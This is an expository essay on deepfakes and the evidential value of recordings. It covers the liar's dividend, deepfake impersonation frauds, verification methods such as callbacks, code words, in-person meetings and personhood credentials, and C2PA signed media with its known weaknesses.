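If a real flower provides 10 units of food and an empty mimic wastes 1 unit of effort, visiting is worthwhile as long as more than 1 flower in 11 is real. If the mimic is a carnivorous plant and the loss is 1,000 units, more than 99 percent of the flowers have to be real. Similarly, a driver can sensibly act on a video of a traffic jam that may well be fake, since a needless detour wastes only ten minutes. That much doubt would be far too high for acting on a video that could end someone's career.

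Mimics need the signal they copy to stay fairly reliable. If predators stopped avoiding banded snakes, harmless snakes would gain nothing from their bands. Atencia-Linares and Artiga see this as a strong reason to doubt Fallis's conclusion, since fakers also benefit when people trust video. But a fraudster who hopes to steal €95 million once has little reason to care whether anyone believes the next caller. Some fakers also want people to stop trusting video. Harris describes propagandists who spread contradictory stories to disorient people and make them hesitate to believe anything.

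Fallis's snake example suggests that the damage depends on how many fakes exist. Harris disagrees. He imagines that a politician's opponents are about to fake a video of the politician using a slur, but drop the plan when a genuine one appears. A viewer who believes the genuine video is right, but could easily have been fooled, even though no such fakes exist. Harris also denies that the ability to make fakes is enough to do the damage, because everyone is able to lie and people still learn from what others tell them. He thinks the threat comes from how prone an environment is to contain convincing fakes of the relevant kind, which depends on people's ability and motives to make and remove them. A video of a politician using a slur is therefore more doubtful than one of the same politician saying a platitude, which hardly anyone has a reason to fake.

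Forgers weigh gain against cost, so fewer subjects are safe as forgery gets cheaper. In 2022 Harris thought fakes posed little threat to what people learn about their friends and family, unless they knew technically skilled pranksters. Cheap voice cloning has since made it worthwhile to impersonate people who are unknown outside their own circle.

Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, starts from a well-known thought experiment. Henry drives through countryside full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. He correctly believes it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he would have believed the same of any of the fakes. They call such a belief unsafe, meaning that someone who formed it the same way could easily have been wrong. In Matthews's version, a radiologist correctly reads a genuine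 scan as free of tumours, unaware that a hacker has added fake tumours to the other scans in the batch. Matthews based the case on an experiment in which radiologists failed to recognise fake tumours 90 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time even after a warning.

Safety depends on how easily an error could have happened, not on how probable it was. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, whose theory of knowledge Matthews examines, defines it this way partly to deal with lotteries, where a win is improbable but could easily happen. By this standard, one convincing fake that a viewer could easily have come across makes her true beliefs from genuine videos unsafe. Matthews concludes that Pritchard's theory rules out knowledge from online video, even if nearly everything people believe from it is true. He treats this as a problem for the theory and suggests John Greco's alternative, which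 requires only that a person's way of judging be right almost always. He also acknowledges studies in which some people say Henry does know he is looking at a barn.

Judging evidence by safety can lead to a different conclusion than judging it by the likelihood ratio. The hacker only adds tumours, so a clean scan is as strong a sign of healthy lungs as before, and only scans that show a tumour are weaker evidence. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know the odds, and a one-in-a-million risk of tampering hardly changes them. In a public dispute, though, the losing side only needs to point to the possibility that the evidence is fake, and a single famous fake can be enough for that.

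### When forgers imitate the source

Harris's main defence is to pay attention to where a video comes from. Parents who hear rumours of poisoned sweets can still let their children go trick-or-treating at houses they trust, and viewers can still learn from videos on channels they trust, however many fakes circulate elsewhere. A reliable broadcaster's decision to show a clip adds to the evidence from the clip itself. But someone who relies on fewer sources misses some true information.

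Matthews objects that viewers will become worse at telling which videos look trustworthy. This objection only partly answers Harris, because a viewer who knows who published a video has less need to judge it by its appearance. Habgood-Coote notes that, from Rini's point of view, Harris concedes her main claim with this defence, since someone who believes a video because of its publisher is already treating it as a form of testimony.

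The defence therefore depends on knowing who the publisher is, and forgers can imitate publishers, just as the Fideuram fraudsters imitated a chief executive and a lawyer. A broadcaster's logo and a newsreader's voice on a forwarded clip are not independent confirmation, because whoever faked the clip could easily have added both. Finding the clip on the broadcaster's own website is much stronger evidence, because a forger would have had to break into the site or deceive the editors to put it there.

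Editors can be deceived, so a trusted source's word about a recording is only as reliable as the checks it made. Rini imagines a politician who joins a television news programme by video call and says something disgraceful. The politician's staff then insist that an actor with real-time face-swapping software made the call. The broadcaster can truthfully confirm that it received and aired the call, but that is weak evidence of who was speaking unless somebody checked the caller's identity before the interview.

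Authentication persuades only people who trust whoever provides it. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after suffering a stroke and disappearing from public view for months. Some of his opponents thought that he had died and that the military was using a deepfake to stay in power. According to Rini, the accusation contributed to a failed coup, though the video now seems to have been genuine. Official assurances could do little to persuade people who suspected the authorities of forging it. Bongo later reappeared, which was much harder to explain away.

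### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also help people caught on genuine recordings. In a 2019 law review article, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend. They argue that as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, some people will escape responsibility by dismissing real recordings as fake. So warnings about deepfakes, which may protect people from fraud, can also make this excuse more believable.

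People tried this kind of excuse before convincing fakes were common. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording of their interview. Fukuda admitted that the voice sounded like his but said he could not be sure, because he heard his own voice only through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) gives a more recent example from the 2024 US election, when Trump falsely claimed that photographs of the large crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. Anyone who had been there could contradict him, but far fewer people can usually contradict a lie about a private recording.

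Rini asks what would have happened if an audio recording that sounded like Trump colluding with Russian intelligence had emerged late in the 2020 campaign. Although she does not support Trump, she says she would have seriously doubted it because so many people had a motive to fake it. She expects opinion would have split along party lines, but does not estimate how many people would have accepted a denial. In the online listening game described in the previous section, players rejected real voices more often over time. This is indirect evidence that people have become readier to doubt genuine recordings, though changes in the test may explain part of the increase.

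A calculation with invented numbers shows where the liar's dividend comes from. Suppose 1 damaging tape in 100 is fake. Suppose also that innocent targets of a fake always deny it, while people caught on a genuine tape deny it only one time in five because they see little hope of success. A denial is then five times as likely if the tape is fake, so it lowers the odds that the tape is genuine from 99:1 to about 20:1. The public can still be 95 percent sure that the tape is genuine.

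Now suppose that fakes become so common that one damaging tape in three is fake, and that nine guilty people out of ten try a denial. The odds that a tape is genuine start at 2 to 1, and a denial lowers them only to 1.8 to 1, because guilty and innocent people now deny at almost the same rate. Yet the probability that the tape is genuine is down to 64 percent, and nearly all of the doubt that helps a guilty speaker comes from other people's fakes. Innocent people are also worse off, because when one of them truthfully says that a tape is fake, the public still has reason to think it is probably genuine.

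The dividend also weakens the discipline that Rini thinks recordings impose on speakers. Someone who cares only about the consequences will lie about a public event when

gain from the lie > chance that someone recorded the event × chance that the recording convinces people × penalty

If there is a 30 percent chance of a recording and the penalty for lying is €100,000, a lie has an expected cost of €28,500 when genuine recordings convince people 95 percent of the time. If they convince people only 64 percent of the time, the expected cost falls to €19,200, and lies worth between those two amounts become profitable. More cameras could make up for this, since a 45 percent chance of a recording would raise the expected cost to €28,800. Recordings from several unconnected people would also help.

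How far a liar can exploit the doubt depends on where the recording came from. Rini imagines Nixon dismissing the Watergate tape as the work of voice-editing software. Even if such software had existed in 1974, he would have struggled to convince people, because his own system had made the tape and he had surrendered it himself after long legal resistance. His supporters could believe it without trusting his enemies. The imaginary Trump tape has no known origin, so listeners have little to judge it by except how it sounds.

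Diamantis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion even for "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and which no expert can distinguish from genuine recordings. They argue that courts can handle these much as they have long handled witnesses who might be lying, by examining the circumstances instead of taking the evidence at face value. Much of a recording's value as evidence would then depend on whether people can say how they got it and whether there is reason to believe them, instead of on the image itself.

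Doubt about recordings is harder on some people than on others. Rini notes that video has sometimes helped marginalised groups confront a public that did not believe them, as when people in the United States used their phones to film police brutality against Black people. A bystander with no reputation or institution behind her could persuade strangers with her footage alone. She now also needs other people's footage of the same scene, or someone the doubters already trust who can confirm where her video came from.

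## Meeting in person, calling back and shared secrets

Appearing in person can settle doubts that a recording cannot. In July 2026, a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread on social media. His office then released a genuine photograph to end the speculation about his health. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that detection tools eventually caught the fake, which carried an invisible watermark, but that none could prove the second photograph was real. A short meeting with reporters who already knew him would have settled whether he was alive and awake.

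Meeting in person is slow and expensive, so people also rely on remote checks, such as calling back on a known number or asking for an agreed word. Some of these checks are strong, but each depends on something an attacker might control.

### What a meeting establishes

Meeting in person establishes that a living person is there. If the person checking already knows the visitor, it also establishes that the visitor is the same person they met before. No AI system can yet produce a convincing human body, so a forger has to send a real person who looks enough like the target to fool an acquaintance and who risks arrest. The forger has to do this again for every meeting, so they can deceive far fewer people this way than with a cloned voice, which can call ten thousand people in a day.

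A visitor's face is much weaker evidence to someone who has never met him. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test in which passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else. Even if they had accepted every correct photograph, a match would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 7 (1 / 0.14).

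Meeting someone in person doesn't prove their legal name or their right to act for a company. That proof depends on documents and the registers behind them. The person may also be lying or repeating someone else's words.

### Stand-ins, coerced visitors and borrowed words

Suppose a company insists on interviewing a remote programmer in person, and the applicant pays a more skilled friend to go. The interviewers correctly conclude that their visitor is a good programmer, but they mistakenly assume that the same person will do the work. They can't notice the switch because they have never met the applicant. If the new employee has to meet the same interviewers in person on the first day, the applicant will need the friend again then and at every later visit.

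The US Department of Justice alleges that North Korea has sent out thousands of IT workers who, with helpers in the United States and elsewhere, used stolen American identities to get remote jobs at American companies. Some gained access to source code and to restricted data from a defence contractor in California. Because the scheme ran online, one compulsory interview in person would have made it harder, though a local helper might have attended in the worker's place. Regular in-person meetings with the same colleagues would have been much harder to fake.

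Meeting someone in person can confirm her identity without revealing that she is being coerced. Suppose a woman comes to withdraw her savings from a branch where the manager has known her for years, while a man who has threatened her son waits outside. The manager has almost perfect evidence of who she is, but it doesn't tell him whether she wants to withdraw the money. Unlike someone on the telephone, he can take her into a room and talk to her alone. *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, part of a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires staff who check identities to be trained in spotting coercion and manipulation. At on-site sessions, staff must also have a discreet way to flag a suspicious case.

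Criminals also meet victims in person. In gold courier scams, someone posing as a government official or a support technician persuades the victim to hand cash or precious metals to a courier who comes to the door. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about 725 complaints of this kind and $311.8 million in losses, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. Gangs will risk sending someone in person for sums that large. The visit may reassure the victim, but it doesn't show who sent the courier.

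A visitor might also repeat an AI system's words, either memorized beforehand or heard through an earpiece. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the meeting. An examiner testing whether a student understands a subject learns little from borrowed answers, and has to ask for something the student must do alone, such as a drawing made on the spot without devices. A seller who wants a buyer's commitment can accept it no matter who wrote the words, because the buyer will owe the money.

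A visitor's pitch can be more persuasive when a language model wrote it. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites an experiment with week-long conversations in which 46 percent of people complied with a scam agent run by a language model, compared with 18 percent for human operators. Someone who hears such a pitch in person may attribute its charm to the visitor.

### Why a video call is no longer a meeting

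On a video call, the viewer sees only what the other person's device sends, and software can replace the camera's picture with a prepared or generated one. A video call used to seem close to a meeting in person because nobody could fake a face that moved and talked.

The best-known example is the Hong Kong video-meeting fraud of January 2024. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The transfers totaled about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). According to Ashraf, the criminals built the meeting from pre-recorded deepfakes, and there is no record that the employee tried to check the request by another route. Breaking off a confidential meeting to check senior colleagues' identities would have seemed rude.

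Criminals have since used the same method to impersonate more prominent people. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a fake meeting about the Strait of Hormuz that appeared to include Singapore's president, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and Canada's foreign minister. Someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet sent the invitation by WhatsApp. The fake prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks, and a fake lawyer then contacted the victim separately to ask for money. The victim lost at least S$4.9 million, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore police obtain deepfake footage used in S$4.9 million government impersonation scam* (2026).

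All the speech in that meeting came through one account and did not match the speakers' lips, so the police think the criminals laid false audio over pre-recorded video. The criminals knew whom they had invited, so they could prepare even the personal acknowledgement in advance. Neither this fraud nor the one at Arup required a fake that could hold a conversation, because the victims had good reason to listen politely without interrupting.

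Companies in Singapore have faced smaller scams of this kind. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving Impersonation Of Companies' Senior Executives* (2026) reports at least ten cases since January 2025 in which fraudsters posed as a victim's boss on WhatsApp, sometimes following up with Zoom calls. Losses totalled at least S$13.5 million. In one case from March 2025, a finance director joined a video conference after a message from a fake chief financial officer. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) reports that police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced and withheld more than US$499,000 four days after the first message.

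The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, of which only 22,364 involved AI. Those complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints involving AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
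| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating the government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Only 135 such complaints involved AI, but their average loss was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all complaints of this type. Victims lost a little over $5 million to "distress" calls, in which criminals use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble.

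The true figures for AI are probably higher, because victims who never noticed the AI cannot report it, a point the FBI makes about investment fraud. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (November 2026) announced the case of the fake executives and lawyers. The prosecutors' total of $129 million is more than four times the FBI's 2025 figure for AI-assisted business email compromise, though the alleged scheme lasted longer and had victims around the world. The charges are unproven. Even if the FBI's figure is several times too low, most of the money businesses lose to email compromise is still lost to frauds with no reported AI, which a check that stops only deepfakes would miss.

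### Calling back on a known number

A second-channel check means confirming a request by a route that the requester did not choose and does not control. In its most common form, the person who received the request:

1. ends the conversation, whether it came by phone, message or video;
2. finds a number for the supposed requester that was on file before the request arrived;
3. dials it and asks him to describe what he requested.

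Asking the boss to describe the request is better than reading it out to him. An impostor can say yes to "Did you want €40,000 sent to Lisbon?" without knowing any details of the request, and a distracted boss may say yes even if he never made it.

The invented accounts employee from the first section had odds of only 1.4 to 1 that her caller was genuine. Suppose she now calls her boss's usual number. If the request is genuine, he answers and confirms it 95 percent of the time. If it is fraudulent, the attacker has taken over that number in 1 case out of 200. A confirmation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.005 = 190 and raises her odds to 266 to 1. The call is strong evidence, however well the attacker can imitate her boss's voice, because the attacker probably doesn't control her boss's number.

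To defeat the callback, an attacker must therefore control the number the company calls. One method is a SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades or bribes a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. An easier method is to send the company a "new phone number" for the boss a few weeks before the fraud, so that the company has the attacker's number on file. Companies can prevent this by using the old contact details to confirm every change. Ashraf predicts that criminals will intercept more callbacks as calling back becomes more common, but has not yet tested this prediction.

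Some organisations instead use software to compare a caller's voice with a stored sample. A clone that fools the employee may also fool the software, so this check is not a second channel. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of up to 23 percent for voice verification against high-quality synthetic speech. If all the errors at the 23 percent rate are accepted clones, the real person is at most about four times as likely as a clone to produce a match.

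Calling back works badly between strangers. A reporter who wants to interview an unfamiliar expert has no number on file, and Schellmann and Kshirsagar point out that AI can cheaply produce a working website for an organisation, with false records. If the reporter takes the number from that website, the call reaches the forger. A short, well-known public number avoids some of this problem. Singapore's police tell people to ring 1799, a national helpline, to ask whether an approach is a scam.

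A callback also has to go to the person who supposedly made the original request. In the Fideuram case, that was the group's chief executive, not the chairman, who had been deceived and passed the order on.

Sometimes the request itself is enough evidence to reject it. Singapore's police say that government officials will never ask for a money transfer by email, phone or video call. If officials keep to that rule, a genuine official would practically never make such a request, so its likelihood ratio is practically zero, however good the voice and face are. A company can create the same protection by announcing that its executives never order payments by message or call, provided they follow that rule.

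### Code words

Families and small teams can agree on a word in advance and ask for it when a call seems odd. An impostor then has to imitate the voice and also know the word.

Suppose a daughter remembers the family's secret word in an emergency 90 percent of the time, and 2 percent of impostors know it because they have read a chat in which someone once typed it. The correct word is then 45 times as likely to come from the daughter as from an impostor (0.90 / 0.02). A longer or stranger word would barely raise this ratio, since hardly any impostors would guess the word anyway. Keeping it out of messages would help far more, and if only 1 impostor in 500 knew it, the ratio would be 450. A wrong answer is weaker evidence, about ten times as likely from an impostor as from the daughter (0.98 / 0.10), so a parent who hears one should call her back on her usual number before concluding anything.

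An attacker who doesn't know the word may be able to get it from the family. While he talks to the father in the daughter's voice, a partner can ring the daughter in the father's voice and ask her for the word. Families can block this with a rule that the person who receives a call asks for the word and never gives it. The rule would fail if the attacker had taken over the father's number and the daughter rang it, because she, as the caller, would give him the word. Anyone who says the word to someone who may have been an impostor should replace it, preferably at the family's next meal together.

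Questions about shared memories work in a similar way and need no preparation, but they are safe only if the answer has never appeared online. The name of a childhood dog is often on social media, so a quarrel in a car ten years ago is a better choice, if both people remember it the same way.

### Two-person approval

Many companies require two people to approve a payment above a certain size. An attacker then has to deceive both, or deceive one and take over the other's account. The rule also protects against a dishonest employee, whereas a callback made by that employee does not.

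Two-person approval fails when the second person treats the first one's approval as the evidence. If a finance clerk approves a transfer because the chairman wants it, the attacker only had to fool the chairman. The second approver has to check the request independently, for example by calling the person who supposedly made it, finding the contract that the payment belongs to, or asking the company's usual law firm whether the deal exists.

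Fraudsters try to prevent checks by demanding secrecy and speed. Ashraf calls this "decision compression", which means deliberately reducing the time and the ways a victim has to check a request before she must act. A company can take the decision away from her by requiring two approvals for confidential deals, as for any others, and a one-day wait before the first payment to any new account. The wait is a nuisance when the deal is real, but it gives the real chief executive a day to hear about the transfer.

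The two approvers need enough standing to refuse. A junior clerk who expects a reprimand for delaying the chairman's transfer may sign without checking it, which leaves only one person assessing the request.

### Asking for something hard to fake live

On a video call, the person checking can ask the caller to turn sideways, pass a hand slowly across their face or walk to the window. Pre-recorded footage cannot respond, so such a request would probably have exposed the meetings in the Arup and Singapore cases. The FBI describes fraudulent online job interviews in which the applicant's lips did not match the speech, and coughs and sneezes could be heard but not seen.

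Live face-swapping is harder to catch than a recording, because the actor behind the generated face can follow any instruction and the software only has to draw the result. Suppose that genuine callers pass the test 97 percent of the time, recordings never pass, and live face-swaps pass 60 percent of the time. If one impostor in ten uses live face-swapping and the rest use recordings, 6 percent of impostors pass, so a genuine caller is about 16 times as likely to pass as an impostor. If nine in ten use it, 54 percent pass and the ratio falls to 1.8. Better software would lower the ratio further, and the person giving the test doesn't know which software an impostor has.

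Failing the test is more informative than passing it, but bad connections also cause frozen faces and odd edges. An impostor can blame the network and turn off the camera. Anyone who suspects a fake can reasonably hang up and call back, which is a stronger check than the test.

### How one meeting supports later contact

Two people who meet can agree on a code word, write down each other's phone numbers, or let their phones exchange cryptographic keys. Messaging apps such as Signal let users scan a code on each other's screens for this purpose. If a later message matches the key exchanged at the meeting, it came from a device that holds that person's secret key, even if the sender is on another continent and an attacker controls the network. The next section explains how signatures make this possible.

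A key handed over in person can tie later messages to whoever provided it, whether that was an old friend or a stranger who may have lied about his name. However, a thief with an unlocked phone can also send messages with the right key. The key can change when somebody gets a new phone, and an attacker may use this as a pretext for a new key, so the two people should confirm any change by calling a known number or meeting again.

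One meeting can also support many later checks, which spreads out its cost. If the meeting costs €400 in travel and working time and supports a hundred secure conversations, the cost is €4 per conversation. Defenders get some of the advantage that attackers get from reusing a script, and attackers have to steal each key separately.

Governments and large organisations follow the same pattern when they issue digital identities. The identity-proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) defines three assurance levels. At each level, a provider examines evidence about an applicant and then issues or registers an authenticator, a device or secret for logging in later.

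Levels 1 and 2 both allow remote checks, but Level 2 requires more evidence, such as two strong documents instead of one. If a provider's employee examines the applicant by video, the provider needs safeguards against altered media and "injection", which means replacing the camera's picture with prepared video.

Only level 3 requires the applicant to attend an on-site session with an employee of the provider. The employee collects a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint or a picture of the face, and checks for putty or glue that might disguise it. The applicant must also receive or register the first authenticator during an attended visit. If this happens on another day, the provider takes a second sample to make sure the same person has come back.

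NIST lets the employee attend by video if the applicant sits at a kiosk that the provider controls and that cameras or staff guard against tampering. This is much stronger than an ordinary video call because the provider owns the camera and the applicant cannot replace the video feed. An attacker would have to break into the kiosk or go there in person.

### Personhood credentials

Most people who deal with each other online will never meet. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed one remedy in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, perhaps a government or a foundation, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have its credential, then puts one on their phone. The holder can then give a website cryptographic proof that they have a credential without revealing who they are. They appear under a different pseudonym on each site, so the sites cannot link the accounts,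 even if they pool their records with the issuer's.

The proposal relies on it being hard for an AI system to attend in person or forge a sound cryptographic proof. Some issuers could accept an official document that required a visit instead of meeting applicants themselves. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded as Worldcoin, requires people to enroll in person. They look into a metal sphere that photographs their irises, and the company uses the pattern to check that they have not enrolled before.

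A personhood credential establishes less than meeting a friend in person does. It is evidence that some person enrolled and has at most one account on the site. The holder could be dishonest, let an AI system write every post, or have sold the credential to someone else.

Requiring credentials would make some deceptions much more expensive, even if people rented theirs out. Suppose a propagandist wants 10,000 accounts to make an opinion look popular, and people rent out their credentials for €20 each. The accounts would cost €200,000, compared with perhaps a few hundred euros if no credentials were required. A fraudster who needs only one account to deceive someone would pay €20. The scheme therefore protects counts, such as votes, reviews and the apparent size of a crowd, much better than it protects an individual from a fraudster.

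If a site accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to hold five accounts, and a corrupt issuer could create credentials for thousands of people who don't exist. Making credentials expire would limit the trade in stolen ones, but every holder would have to go through verification again.

### Cost, exclusion and privacy

Meeting in person is impractical for many transactions. A bank with customers in every village cannot see each of them before each transfer, and an online shop would lose buyers if it required a visit. NIST designed its lowest level partly to avoid turning away legitimate users or making them give up. The usual solution is to meet once, rely on keys afterwards, and meet again only for decisions where an error would be serious. This works well for a company's finance staff or a family, but less well for someone who needs a service once and lives three hours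 from the nearest office.

Such rules can exclude people who are too ill to travel, are caring for a child, or fled without their papers, as well as those who live far away. Kiosks reduce the travel, and NIST's second level allows a provider to post a confirmation code to a verified home address instead of using biometrics. NIST considers this a reasonable deterrent to large-scale attacks, because collecting thousands of letters is slow. It warns that relatives and close associates can still intercept the letters, so the method is a poor one for a woman hiding her savings from her husband. The remedies are weaker still for people without documents or a fixed address, because somebody has to vouch for them, and that person can make mistakes or demand favours.

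Privacy is the hardest objection to answer for schemes that cover millions of people. Level 3 requires the provider to keep the biometric sample, and people can't replace a fingerprint that leaks. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting personal data in the country. Supporters of personhood credentials reply that unlinkable pseudonyms protect people better than the likely alternative, in which every website asks for a passport. That is a good answer to fears of online tracking, but an issuer may still hold a list of everyone who applied, and in some countries being on such a list, or missing from it, could be dangerous.

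## Signed recordings and attested devices

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check against the matching public key. Two people who exchange public keys at a meeting can use signatures to recognise each other's later messages. Cameras, editing programs and AI services can also sign files to record their provenance, meaning their origin and editing history.

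Better image generators do not make signatures easier to forge, because a forger still needs either the secret key or a way to make the device that holds it sign something false. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks.

### How a camera signs a picture

A camera that signs its pictures works roughly as follows:

1. It computes a fingerprint of the image file, known as a hash. This is a number of fixed length that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.
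2. It writes a short record containing the hash and some claims, such as the camera model and the time.
3. A chip inside the camera signs the record with a secret key that should never leave the chip.
4. The camera attaches the record, the signature and a certificate. In the certificate, an organisation called a certification authority confirms that the public key belongs to this make of camera.
5. The viewer's software computes the hash again, checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on its list of trusted ones.

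RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows how a public key can check something that only a secret key can make. The signer picks two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with a number e. She then uses p and q to find a secret number d, such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For a hash h, the two operations are:

signature s = the remainder when h^d is divided by n

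check: the remainder when s^e is divided by n should equal h

With the tiny primes 5 and 11, n is 55 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 40. If e is 3, d can be 27, because 3 × 27 = 81 = 2 × 40 + 1. If the hash is 2, the signature is the remainder when 2^27 is divided by 55, which is 18. Anyone can check the signature by dividing 18^3 by 55. Since 18^3 = 5,832 = 106 × 55 + 2, the remainder is 2, which matches the hash. If someone alters the picture and its hash becomes 3, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires the secret number 27.

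To find the 27, a forger would have to split 55 into 5 and 11. That is easy for 55, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to split the 617-digit products in modern RSA keys. Real systems also pad the hash before signing it, and many newer devices use elliptic curves instead of RSA.

A valid signature proves that a particular key was used to sign the exact data in a file. If the viewer trusts the certificate, the signature is also strong evidence that a certain make of camera produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. But the camera cannot tell a real scene from a picture of one. If someone photographs a generated image on a good screen, the camera will still give the photograph a valid signature. A camera that also measured distance might reveal that the scene was flat, but it would still sign a picture of actors on a film set.

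### The C2PA standard

The main open standard for signed media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains how the standard works and where it fails. A signed record, called a manifest, travels with the file and can describe how the file was made and where it was edited. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some recent cameras from Canon, Leica and Nikon support the standard. It covers text only in formats that can hold a manifest, such as PDF and Office files.

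When a newspaper crops a signed photograph, the original hash no longer matches. Editing software that follows the standard therefore writes a new manifest describing the change and signs it with its own key. A reader who checks the result has to trust the newspaper's software as well as the camera.

C2PA began certifying products and certification authorities in 2025 and publishes a list of those that conform. Under version 2.3 of the standard, signing certificates also carry security levels, so checking software can distinguish a signature made on a well-protected system from one made on a device that its owner could easily tamper with. The levels will help viewers only if websites show them clearly. In January 2026 there was no agreed way to do this. Young and colleagues expected some sites to display the levels and others to hide weakly protected manifests.

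### Which combinations give high confidence

Young and colleagues examined signed manifests, invisible watermarks and soft hashes together. A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the image or sound that software can read. A soft hash is a fingerprint that stays the same after small edits, so it can match a cropped or compressed copy to an original in a database.

They assumed that a secure online service had created and signed the file and applied all three methods. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was identical to the signed one and that the signer's claims were unchanged. All 20 used one of the two routes at the top of this table.

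| What the checker finds | Confidence in the file's provenance |
|---|---|
| A valid manifest, with a hash that matches the file | High |
| No manifest, but a watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but the hash does not match | Low, because someone has probably edited the file |
| Only a matching soft hash | Lower still, and a person should compare the two files |
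| None of these | None either way |

The second route helps when a website strips the manifest from a picture. It still requires an exact match, so if the site also compresses the picture, the picture belongs in the third row. Most files today are in the bottom row because nobody signed them.

The signer's claims may be false even when confidence in the file is high. Microsoft can vouch for a picture its own AI service generated because the service made and signed it in the same protected system. No online service can vouch in this way for what happened on a street. The strongest provenance is therefore easiest to get for synthetic media, while most disputes are about recordings of real events.

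### Why ordinary cameras fall short

Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high confidence. An online service runs in a guarded data centre, under administrators with good reasons to prevent tampering, whereas a camera or laptop belongs to its user, who may be the forger. On most personal computers the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the secret key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the key on the device.

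They recommend secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a device that its other software cannot read or alter. An enclave can hold the signing key, write the manifest and sign it. The designer also has to protect the path from the camera's sensor to the enclave, or a forger can feed in a prepared image. Modern phones come closer to this design than personal computers do, since they can run the signing program in a protected area and detect many attempts to tamper with the system. Expensive professional cameras may also contain secure chips.

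In 2025, after Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera, a user found that the camera could put a valid signature on an image it had not taken. The camera's software accepted the wrong input, so he did not need to steal a key or break any cryptography. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates so that verification software would no longer treat them as valid.

Revocation limits the damage from a known flaw, but it also harms honest photographers. Their genuine pictures carried the same kind of certificate as the forgeries, so checking software could not distinguish them. Anyone using an out-of-date revocation list would still see a valid signature. In this case the user reported the flaw publicly, but a forger who found it first could have kept quiet and used it on one important picture.

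The people who most need trustworthy cameras often cannot use an online signing service. Someone filming an attack on civilians may have no connection or good reason to stay off the network. Young and colleagues want secure offline signing to become widely available for these cases, even though it is harder to protect than online signing.

### How honest labels can make real pictures look fake

Reversal attacks make authentic media look synthetic, or synthetic media look authentic. Young and colleagues give an example that involves no forged signature or false manifest. An attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, and the tool correctly signs the result as partly AI-modified. A website then shortens this to a label such as "AI-generated", and viewers dismiss a picture that is accurate in every respect that matters.

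An AI label can help someone dismiss a real photo as fake, which is a form of the liar's dividend. A politician photographed at a secret meeting could have a helper use AI to change a patch of wallpaper, then circulate the labelled version. Showing viewers the original picture and marking the edited region would let them see that only the wallpaper had changed. Young and colleagues therefore want websites to keep the full manifest, even if they show only a summary.

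In a second attack, the attacker passes off an AI-generated picture as a camera photo by removing its marks and signing it with a certificate stolen from a real device. Checking software can reject the picture once someone reports the theft, but until then it may show the false claim as verified. A third attack uses older kinds of metadata, such as the date that many cameras attach without a signature. Anyone can edit that date to present last year's flood as today's. If a website displays signed and unsigned information side by side, the signature makes the false date more believable.

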